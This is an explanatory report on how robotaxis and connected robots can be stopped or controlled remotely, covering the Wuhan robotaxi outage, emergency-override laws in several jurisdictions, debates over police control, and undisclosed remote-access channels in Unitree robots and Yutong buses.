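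During a robotaxi outage in Wuhan, China, the doors of the stranded cars opened, but many passengers were afraid to get out. Some were in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes one passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone.

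Lu Guanggu, another passenger, was on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app showed the ride as still in progress, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded.

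If Lu's car could leave the carriageway at that point, its motor and steering worked, and there was somewhere safer for it to go. It had apparently stood in fast traffic because it had no instruction to move. One passenger's account can't establish what happened to 100 cars, but it suggests that some of them could have moved but didn't.

### What stopped the cars

The police blamed a "system failure", a term that doesn't identify the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message about the network is consistent with his explanation, though a company may well play the same message for any kind of problem.

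About a month after the Wuhan outage, the car news site Carscoops (2026) gave another explanation, that Baidu's engineers had themselves sent the cars a command to stop and collect data on the spot. It put the number of cars at around 200. If this is right, the cars stopped because someone with a valid credential told them to, not because of a breakdown.

The evidence for the claim about the command is thin. Carscoops attributes it to an unnamed source, without saying who spoke to that source or how the source would know. Its next paragraph cites the newspaper Nikkei Asia, but only for a meeting between government ministries and eight driverless car companies, so a reader could easily credit Nikkei with the claim too. There seems to be no traceable earlier report of the command, and no official finding supports it. As of July, neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause, according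 to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg news agency report carried by The Star.

A command to stop on the spot would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time and why they stayed in their lanes instead of pulling over. A lost connection would explain the same facts if Baidu's cars stop where they are when they lose contact. Until Baidu or the authorities publish the record of what the company's servers sent that evening, the report of a stop command remains unconfirmed.

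### The permit freeze

Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) reported that in mid-April the Chinese industry ministry, meeting with the police and transport ministries, told local governments to inspect their road tests and correct any problems. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to another city. Baidu's entire Wuhan service stopped during the investigation, but its rivals could keep running their existing cars.

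Bloomberg's report of the permit freeze relied on people who were not authorised to speak, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Similar sources later told Bloomberg that an industry-wide review had finished in late June and that permits had gradually resumed in some cities by 24 July, with one of the first going to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. People in Wuhan had been filming Apollo Go cars back on the streets since early July, some with a safety driver inside.

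A freeze of this kind punishes growth. It gave every company a reason to check its systems, including those that had had no outage, but it would not have moved a single car off the ring road. And because the government lifted it without publishing a cause, other operators can't tell whether they should be looking for a weak network link or for an engineer with too much access. (In August the legislature began to consider a road safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).)

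### Keeping an overload small

The queue calculation gives a rough way to compare the remedies for an overload. Each row below changes one thing about the 800-car case.

| Change | Average response | Cars moving | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 minutes | 280 | 520 |
| Twice as many assistants | 0.9 minutes | 560 | 240 |
| Half as many requests from each car | 1.7 minutes | 560 | 240 |
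| 450 cars taken off the road | 0.5 minutes | 280 | 70 |

The company could hire enough assistants to avoid a queue in an emergency, but this would be expensive. It would need 160 assistants to serve 800 cars, and 90 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It might do better to train other employees to help in an emergency, although they would be doing the job for the first time in months.

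Halving the number of requests frees as many cars as doubling the staff, and it costs far less once the software exists. But engineers can only remove the requests they have thought of. Taking cars off the road works whatever the cause, as long as the operator acts before a jam forms, because blocked cars can do little with a command to go home.

The hotline needs its own staff. If the company moved 5 of the 70 assistants from the cars to answering only police and fire crews, the average car would wait 4.2 minutes instead of 3.7. The extra half minute is worth it if nobody with an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi has to wait for an answer.

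### Limiting one command

None of this helps when the cars stop because of a command. The standard precaution is to send the command in stages. An engineer who wants data from 1,000 cars could send the command to 10 of them, watch for ten minutes, then send it to 100, and then to the rest. If the command stops cars in the fast lane, it stops 10 of them instead of 1,000. Waymo also sent its cars back to the depots "in waves", which probably kept them from creating a second jam on the way.

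Staging works only if the engineer waits between stages. A firmer safeguard is a hard limit on how many vehicles one command can reach, which the software enforces unless a second person approves an exception. The limit has to sit on the company's servers because each car receives only its own copy of the command, with no information about how many others received it. It should probably count cars by road as well as by fleet, since twenty stopped cars would close a bridge but be only a nuisance if spread across a city. There appears to be no public information on whether Baidu, Waymo or any other robotaxi company has such a limit.

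An operator sometimes has to reach every car quickly, and a limit on how many cars can be commanded at once gets in the way. If a new software version has started to ignore red lights, someone could die while the operator works through the fleet 10 cars at a time. The same delay could be deadly when cars have to clear an evacuation route. A company can mostly avoid this problem by setting the limit according to what the command does. "Finish the trip and park" is fairly safe to send to every car at once. "Stop where you are" is dangerous on a motorway even for one car, so sending it to a large group ought to require a second signature and a recorded reason. The red-light fault is harder to handle because stopping and driving on are both dangerous, and somebody will have to choose between them within minutes.

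Limits on commands also don't protect against a shared fault. If a server goes down and 100 cars lose contact, there is no command to block. An operator can divide its fleet among several independent servers and mobile networks so that one failure affects only some of the cars. An analyst quoted by Wang wants companies to re-examine their backups in the car, at the centre and in the link between them.

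### A fallback that clears the lane

The remaining remedy is for the car to drive itself out of the traffic lane before stopping when it gets no answer, loses its connection or is ordered to stop. Zhu told Wang that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have done this. It would also have helped in San Francisco, because a car can wait at the kerb for 40 minutes without holding up an ambulance. It is the only remedy that works whether the trouble comes from a queue, a command or a fault, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

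Current definitions don't require it. China Daily described the stops in San Francisco as a built-in minimal risk condition that made the cars halt in place. Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum requirement for this term, so that not every stop qualifies. He would also tie the term to the level of automation a company may claim. A level 4 car handles its own failures, while a level 3 car needs a human to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, although the industry calls its robotaxis level 4.

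The fallback also has limits. As Markey's office objected, a confused car may not find a safe place to stop, and pulling across two lanes of fast traffic without being sure of the gap can be worse than staying put. Some elevated roads have no shoulder. In the Presidio on 4 July there may have been no free space at the roadside, and some of the cars stood there until their batteries were flat. After that, nobody could have moved them remotely, even with a good connection, and the city had to wait for tow trucks.

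## Laws that require an override and whom they give it to

During the San Francisco blackout, emergency crews who wanted a robotaxi moved had to ask Waymo and wait. A law can require the company to answer faster, or it can give crews a control they can operate themselves. Most lawmakers have chosen the first option. Of the laws in the table, only California's clearly gives police and firefighters their own control, and only in cars already equipped with one.

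| Law | Override it requires | Who works it | How fast | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 38751 (remote) | Remote staff who can immobilise the car, move it or let an official move it | Company staff, at an official's request | 30 seconds to reach a human | 1 July 2026 |
| California, section 38751 (on board) | Access to the car's own override, if it has one | Police and firefighters | No limit set | 1 July 2026 |
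| California, SB 1246 | Neutral, movement or switch-off by remote staff, for commercial cars without manual controls | Company staff, at an official's request | 30 seconds to reach a human; fines possible after 30 minutes | 1 July 2028 |
| Texas rules | No direct control known; a licence and an emergency response plan | The company | No limit known | 2026 |
| China's national standard | A "deactivation override" | Not publicly clear | Not publicly clear | 1 July 2027 |
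| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A stop button or similar procedure for high-risk AI | A person chosen by the organisation that uses the system | No limit set | December 2027 at the earliest |

### California's 30-second rule

Section 38751 covers companies whose cars run with no human operator on board. Besides the voice link on each car, the company must provide a free telephone line for emergency officials and staff it whenever one of its cars is on a public road. A remote human must answer within 30 seconds on either the voice link or the telephone line.

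The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. The section sets no deadline for moving the car, so a company that answers in 20 seconds and then takes half an hour to move the car has still met the requirement. The limit would have helped in December 2025, when callers waited up to 53 minutes, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

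The wording also leaves unclear whether the remote human needs more than one way to intervene. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, that person must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, "or" move it as the official directs. A company might argue that any one of these is enough. However, staff who could only immobilise cars couldn't move one that had already stopped in front of an ambulance. The legislature presumably meant staff to have whichever ability the emergency calls for, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

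The clause on on-board overrides is clearer about its purpose. Police and firefighters must be able to stop the car completely or move it "as necessary to address the emergency", and the manufacturer must train them. The clause doesn't mention ambulance crews, so they have no stated right to the override, though they can phone the company like any other first responder. It also doesn't require anyone to build an override.

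Driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from both the voice link and the on-board clause, so a firefighter standing next to one has to find the phone number and call it.

The section's main sanction is that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may not renew a company's permit, or let it operate in more places or conditions, unless the company certifies that it complies. This gives companies a good reason to set up the phone line, but a certificate is weak evidence that someone answers it at all hours.

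### Clearing an area

Under Section 38751, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can send an "emergency geofencing message" that marks an area to avoid. The sender can identify the area by street address, junction or coordinates, and must say how long the closure will last. An agency has to arrange this in advance, and the company has up to 30 business days to give it the necessary details. The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to its fleet, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave the area.

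The DMV's rules repeat this duty, but in a weaker form than the department first proposed. The 2025 proposal, described in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, would have prohibited driverless operation in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed it to resume. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed with commenters that this went beyond the statute. The adopted definition requires only that the manufacturer direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for the time the official has set.

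Suppose a dispatcher closes six blocks for an hour and one robotaxi is trapped behind a fire engine. Under the 2025 proposal, that car would have been operating where the rules prohibited it. Under the final definition, the company meets its obligation by telling the car to leave. Its other cars may return after the hour unless an official extends the closure, which is easy to forget during a fire.

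The department's public description is stricter than the definition in its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release issued the day the state approved the rules, says that cars may not enter the area, that any car inside must exit, and that the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate this. In a dispute over a boxed-in car, the adopted text should count for more than the press release.

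The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, Waymo cars jammed the streets around the Presidio after the Fourth of July fireworks. The city may not have been able to use a geofencing message to keep them out beforehand, because the law defines an emergency as "sudden" and "unexpected", and a scheduled fireworks show is neither. A jam that blocks an ambulance might qualify, but by then a message to leave may come too late.

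The DMV also decided who may give cars remote commands. Its original proposal would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to hold a state permit. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the final rules require the permit only for remote drivers, while assistants need an ordinary driving licence. The DMV therefore adopted the distinction between advising and driving that Koopman disputes. The assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals would not have needed a permit in California.

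### Orders that go through the company

California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo's cars from state freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which the cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

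An order like this affects far more cars than any police officer could, but it depends on Waymo to carry it out. If a company refused, the department could take action against its permit, which is a serious threat to a business but a slow way to stop a vehicle. An order to a company suits a danger that lasts for weeks, such as software that misreads road cones.

Traffic citations work even more slowly. Since July, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The same rules require companies to give emergency crews a plan for removing a car from the road. The plan can save crews a lot of time if the car has controls they can operate.

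### The emergency steering wheel

California came close to requiring such a control. Senate Bill 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses the March version, which would have required every commercial driverless car to have an emergency steering wheel. First responders, tow operators and the company's own technicians could have used it to steer, brake and move the car.

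The March version would also have required a technician at the scene within 10 minutes of a call and at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would need 1,000 remote workers on duty, while Waymo had about 70. Opponents pointed out that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits, so a technician could not always arrive in 10 minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected more generally to using rigid instructions instead of performance rules. The committee's analysis noted a possible conflict with a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would allow some cars without manual controls and override state law.

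The legislature dropped the provisions on the steering wheel, the 10-minute limit and the staffing ratio. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), applies the new override duty to commercial cars without manual controls. The company's remote staff must be able to drive such a car where an official directs, switch it off and keep it stationary, or put it into neutral so that the official can move it. The list again uses "or". If the car can't be moved in any of these ways, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator. The DMV cannot permit the deployment of a car that fails to comply.

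A firefighter who needs to move a car with no steering wheel will still depend on a remote operator and a working connection. An emergency steering wheel would have removed that dependence, but it would have needed a lock to keep thieves out, and every fire crew would have needed the key.

The signed law does more to address overloaded staff. A manufacturer must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it identifies in its planning. It must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, unless a wider network failure has cut the car's connection. These requirements cover the kind of queue that formed in San Francisco in December 2025, but probably not a night when a crowd overloads the phone network.

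If a shared fault strands many cars at once, the company must immediately tell local authorities the cars' locations and condition. It must also send technicians to any cars it can't recover remotely. Before this law, companies had no duty to send anyone to the scene, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). The DMV has until July 2028 to publish guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive.

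Cities also gain a power that San Francisco's mayor lacked after the Fourth of July. A city attorney or county counsel can sue, and a court can impose up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician, not when the car stops. Crews who spend the first ten minutes trying to solve the problem by phone would benefit from making that request at the start.

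### Texas and Congress

Texas introduced licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The statute behind the rules, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, requires the plan to explain how crews can contact the company's support staff and safely remove or tow the vehicle. It does not appear to set a time limit for support staff to answer, or to require companies to fit vehicles with a control that police can use.

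In March 2026, a police officer in Austin drove away a Waymo car that was blocking an ambulance. The officer seems to have relied on access that Waymo had chosen to provide. Another company could file a plan in which officers call a number and wait. Texas can withdraw a company's authorisation if its service endangers the public.

A national rule could remove the difference between states. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set nationwide standards meant to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency work. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that the bill has support among San Francisco's leaders.

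### China's deactivation override

On 4 August 2026, about four months after the Wuhan outage, the Chinese government announced its first mandatory safety standard for advanced automated driving. It includes a "mandatory deactivation override" and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The standard covers cars that need a human back-up driver (level 3) and cars that can drive without one (level 4).

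The public reports do not make clear who will hold this override. In a level 3 car, the obvious holder is the person in the driver's seat. China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that such cars must monitor whether the driver is ready and able to take over, which makes sense only if the driver has a way to take over. A level 4 robotaxi may have nobody in that seat. The override could then belong to a passenger, the company's remote staff or the police, and each choice carries different risks. A passenger who panics might switch off the system in a fast lane. A police override would give the state a direct way to stop private journeys, though there appears to be no good evidence so far that the standard gives officials such a control.

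The word "deactivation" also suggests that the override would only switch off a car's driving system. That helps when a car is doing something dangerous, but it is at most the first step in dealing with a stranded one. The cars in Wuhan had already stopped, and somebody would still have had to drive, push or tow them off the ring road.

### The UN regulation and the EU's stop button

In January 2026, a working party of the United Nations forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles approved a draft global regulation on automated driving. The draft mainly covers the approval of vehicles before they go on sale. It requires a manufacturer to show that it manages safety properly, present evidence that its automated driving system is safe, and monitor how the system performs in use. Such rules can determine what controls a car has, but national law determines whether a police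 officer may use them on a public road. The starting date also depends on when each country applies the regulation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires a way to stop "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The supplier must build such a system so that the people assigned to oversee it can intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The organisation that uses the system chooses those people and must give them the necessary training and authority. Article 14 does not give regulators or the police the power to stop a system, and it does not specify how quickly the system must stop.

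This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to robotaxis. The act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle approval laws and requires the European Commission to take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under them. This may be better, because "a halt in a safe state" is much harder to define for a car on an elevated road, as the events in Wuhan showed, than for software that ranks job applications.

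### Should police have their own control?

The idea of direct police control is older than the robotaxi business. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* discusses a report by the research organisation RAND for the US National Institute of Justice. In one of RAND's scenarios, a police officer directing traffic gestures at a car and it stops. In another, an officer orders an empty car away from an emergency, and the car notifies its owner. The first is ordinary driving, since human drivers also have to obey such gestures, but the second is an override and requires some proof that the order comes from a police officer.

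The argument for giving officers direct control is speed. In August 2025 a driverless car got stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office. An officer with direct control would not have to wait for a free company employee, and the worst delays happen when thousands of requests arrive at once.

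A company can be out of reach because its staff are busy or because the network is down. A police officer with a remote control could act without the staff, but during a network outage the officer's command can't reach the car, and only a control inside it will work. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for an onboard lever or neutral switch, but a weaker one for an app that lets police command cars from a distance.

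The most obvious danger of giving officers direct control is impersonation. When an officer has to ask the company, a remote worker who doubts the request can call the police dispatcher to check it, but with direct control no one is there to notice a stolen credential.

The risk also grows with the number of people who hold credentials. If each credential had a 1 in 200 chance per year of being stolen, lent or misused, a company with 300 remote staff would expect 1.5 such cases a year, while a police force with 20,000 credentialed officers would expect 100. These figures are illustrative, and a police force might guard its credentials better than a company does, but its rate of cases per credential would have to be nearly 70 times lower to get the same total.

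Officers could also abuse a valid credential, for example to stop a former partner's taxi or hold up cars on their way to a protest. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that police who stop a car also seize its passengers in the legal sense, so a remote stop would presumably need legal grounds, like a roadside stop. The car could not check those grounds, but a company employee who had to carry out the order might question it and would be a witness to it.

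In RAND's scenarios, an officer with judicial clearance could also find out from a car who its occupants are and where it has been. Techdirt argues that this kind of access would attract hackers and extend surveillance, and that the RAND report mentions the risks without offering many solutions. A crew clearing a blocked lane needs to move the car but does not need its travel records, so there is no reason for one credential to allow both.

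On balance, the evidence favours giving police a limited control inside the car rather than a remote one. The control could be designed to work only once the car has stopped, to allow only neutral or walking pace, and to alert the company whenever somebody uses it. A thief with a stolen key would then have to be at the car and could move only that car, slowly. The control would not stop a moving car, but a driverless car is already supposed to pull over for a police car's lights and siren, and failing to do so is a fault for the company to fix.

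Officers would also need to know how the control works. SB 1246 requires California's police training commission to create a course that covers manual overrides, but officers don't have to take it. An officer unfamiliar with the control may well call the company instead.

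## Remote access that owners were not told about

The laws on emergency overrides concern publicly known controls, but some machines also have a remote channel that their buyers have never heard of. The best documented case is Unitree's Go1 robot dog, released in 2021.

### How a support channel becomes a security hole

A robot in a laboratory or a home normally sits behind a router that blocks connections from outside, so an engineer at the factory can't reach it to diagnose a fault. Vendors can get around this with a tunnel. When the robot starts up, it opens a connection to an outside server, which the router allows because the connection comes from inside the network. An engineer with the right key can then reach the robot through that connection.

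This is useful if the owner has agreed to it. A few design choices can turn it into a security hole, and none of them looks very alarming by itself:

- *The channel is on by default.* It reaches every machine sold, including those whose owners never want remote help.
- *Nobody tells the owner.* An owner who doesn't know about the channel can't block it or check who has used it.
- *One secret opens every machine.* A single leak exposes them all, whereas a separate key for each robot would confine the damage to one.
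- *The owner has no off switch.* Even an owner who finds out must wait for the vendor to close the channel, or go into the software and remove it.

### The tunnel in the robot dog

The Go1 combined all of these. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found its tunnel while tinkering with their own robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). They took the robot's software apart and confirmed on each other's robots that the tunnel worked. AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, then published an advisory, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. The tunnel software came from another Chinese company and started whenever the robot did. The robot's documentation did not mention it, and buyers could not opt in or out.

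The researchers recovered a working key, which let them list every robot on the tunnel network. They counted 1,919 that had connected at some point, mostly from Chinese internet addresses. CyberInsider reports that others had connected from the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that only two robots were still active when the researchers looked. The total shows how widely Unitree had distributed the tunnel, but a stranger could have accessed very few of the robots that week.

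Anyone with the key could view a connected dog's cameras without logging in. If the owner had kept the factory password, the key holder could also take full control of the dog and use it to reach other computers on the same network, behind the firewall. For a university, the network access may well be the greater danger, since an intruder could do more damage through a research network than by controlling a small robot dog.

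The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), rates the flaw 6.6 out of 10, or medium. The rating is this low partly because an attacker first needs a privileged key. The score is a reasonable measure of the danger from strangers, but Unitree already had access to the key. It is therefore of very little use for judging the risk from Unitree or from anyone who could order the company to use the key.

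In December 2023, someone on Twitter told Unitree about a suspected backdoor, but the report was unconfirmed. The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day, and the key stopped working within about two days of publication. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* criticises the company for reacting more than a year late. An unconfirmed tweet is easy to miss, so the delay doesn't prove that Unitree knew how serious the problem was, but the company could evidently have fixed it within days if it had investigated.

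### Unitree's explanation

Unitree called the tunnel a vulnerability and denied that it was a backdoor. In its full statement, which appears in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company distinguished the two by concealment and intent. It pointed out that anyone who logged in to the robot's computer could see the tunnel's files, and said the service existed only to demonstrate remote control to customers. It added that a service agreement on its website mentioned the risks, that the Go1 is offline unless the customer connects it, and that the company had discontinued the model about two years earlier.

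The argument that the program was not concealed is weak. Buyers could find it by searching the robot's file system, but they had not been told about it, and few would search for something they had no reason to suspect. The website agreement would be a better defence if only customers who had accepted it had joined the network, but Makris and Finisterre found that robots around the world enrolled automatically.

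Unitree also said that hackers had illegally obtained the key from the outside company that ran the tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on a user's machine. It did not say whether these hackers were anyone other than the two researchers, so the statement is poor evidence that criminals had used the tunnel. That another company stored the key does little to excuse Unitree, which chose that company and put its software into the robots.

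Unitree says it changed the key on 24 March, and it shut the whole service down on 29 March. AHA! still advised owners to disable the tunnel software on the robot itself, because the problem would return if Unitree issued another valid key.

### A wireless flaw in the newer models

The company said that its later robots had never used the tunnel and had a more secure system instead. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a different flaw in four of those robots, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw was in the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. The link relied on keys built into the software, and someone within radio range could use it to take over the robot completely. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without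 human help.

Security researchers usually tell a vendor about a flaw privately and give it time to produce a fix. Makris and Finisterre began doing this with Unitree in May 2025 but made little progress, and Unitree stopped replying in July. They went public on 20 September, which left owners with robots that had a published flaw and no fix. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". Going public seems to have achieved more than four months of private messages, although Unitree may have begun the work earlier.

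Nottinghamshire Police in England may have been one of those owners. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force had begun testing a Go2, and that the researchers had tried to warn it before publishing but got no reply.

NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that the encryption protecting Unitree's software updates depended on key material that an attacker could obtain. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, cites a report that the G1 regularly sent battery and movement data, and repeatedly sent captured audio, to distant servers. This appears to conflict with Unitree's assurance, in the Go1 statement, that it would take no user data without permission, though sending data is not an override.

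Unitree's robots aren't necessarily less secure than other companies', despite this long list of flaws. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A rival's $100,000 robot could have the same flaws, unreported because no outside researcher has bought one to test.

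### Two buses in a mine

A vendor's access can also worry a customer who has found no flaw or hidden program. In August 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses to find out how much access a manufacturer has to the vehicles it sells. The buses have human drivers, so they are not robots, but few operators have published such a test.

Ruter took two buses into a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. Bus-News calls this the "Lion Cage" test. One bus was new and made by the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch company VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures to anyone outside, and whether the manufacturer could affect the bus.

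The cameras were not connected to the internet, but Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The system that controls the battery and power supply connected to the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it inoperable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

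Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus this way, or that Ruter's own testers had done so. Some accounts claimed more than Ruter reported. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) corrects a German outlet's claim that the investigation had shown 850 buses could be remotely controlled and stopped from China. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, says Ruter concluded that the buses were a national security risk. Ruter's own account mentions risks and measures against them, but not that conclusion.

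Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the unit that handles outside communication has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates need the operator's explicit approval and change only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

Ruter and Yutong agree that the channel exists but disagree about which systems Yutong can control through it. Yutong denies that it can steer a bus remotely, but Ruter never claimed it could. Their accounts are hard to reconcile on whether Yutong can stop a bus by cutting its battery power. Yutong's engineers could settle much of this by trying to cut a parked bus's power through the channel while Ruter watches. If the check for the operator's approval is in Yutong's own software, Yutong could presumably change it.

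Ruter decided not to rely on that check. The Yutong bus's critical systems connect to the outside world through only one route, so Ruter can cut that route, or delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. These measures protect Ruter whether or not Yutong is telling the truth. Inspection works less well if the inspectors can't understand what an update does, and Ruter expects later buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely connected.

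The comparison between the two buses doesn't show how Chinese and European manufacturers differ in general. One bus was new and the other was three years old, and remote updates have become more common since the older one was built. Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also has remote updates. Comparing an old Yutong with a new Mercedes might have given the opposite result.

### Four explanations for the same evidence

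When researchers find undisclosed remote access, people quickly disagree about why it was there. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, told Axios that the Go1 tunnel was an "intentional and dangerous breach" of national security. Makris, who found the tunnel, said he could not tell whether Unitree meant to build a surveillance tool or had just designed the robot sloppily. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 408*, was unsure whether the Chinese state was behind it or Unitree had abandoned a product meant for the Chinese market.

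At least four explanations fit the finding.

| Explanation | What fits it in the Go1 case | What would support it further |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover support tool | Remains of an older, inactive tunnel in the software | Dated support records showing that staff once used the tunnel and then stopped |
| Careless design | A shared key and an unchanged factory password | The same mistakes in places where they bring the vendor no advantage |
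| Commercial control | An unfinished payment page for the tunnel service | Contracts or internal messages about locking or charging customers remotely |
| State-directed access | Automatic enrolment of robots worldwide | Government orders, or records of sessions aimed at police, military or research sites |

The tunnel's existence hardly helps to choose between the four explanations, because each would account for it. Records of who used it could help much more. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Unitree had built in remote access for the Chinese state. If the tunnel is equally likely under all four explanations, finding it should leave that figure at 10 per cent. But suppose the tunnel company's records showed sessions aimed mainly at police and military robots, and that this pattern was 20 times as likely under state direction as under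 the other explanations. The odds would then rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69 per cent. There appears to be no public record of who used the tunnel before March 2025.

The available evidence points to an unfinished product and careless design. The payment page suggests that Unitree planned to sell remote access as a service, a milder commercial motive than wanting leverage over customers who fall behind on their payments. The Bluetooth flaw points to carelessness, because a government that wanted to control robots abroad would gain little from a weakness that works only within Bluetooth range, especially if the vendor can already change the robots through software updates. The simplest explanation for the Yutong bus's remote access is that it is a support tool in current use.

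Remote access built for a harmless reason can still be unsafe. A company may build a tunnel to help its customers, forget about it for three years and then receive a government order to hand over the key. Makris and Finisterre argue in their report, quoted by SecurityWeek, that the user should always decide whether such a function is on. An owner with that choice doesn't need to work out the vendor's motive.

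### Restrictions by country of origin

Governments have mostly responded with rules based on where a machine comes from. The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule restricts cars and components linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027 for certain software and model year 2030 for the hardware that connects a car to outside networks. Because of the rule, Polestar, a Swedish brand majority-owned by a Chinese company, can't sell new cars in the United States starting with the 2027 model year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path*.

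On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took a much broader measure on robots by adding all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. A device on the list can't get the authorisation that most electronics need before anyone may import or sell them. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) attributes the addition partly to the risk that hostile actors might "remotely commandeer the robots".

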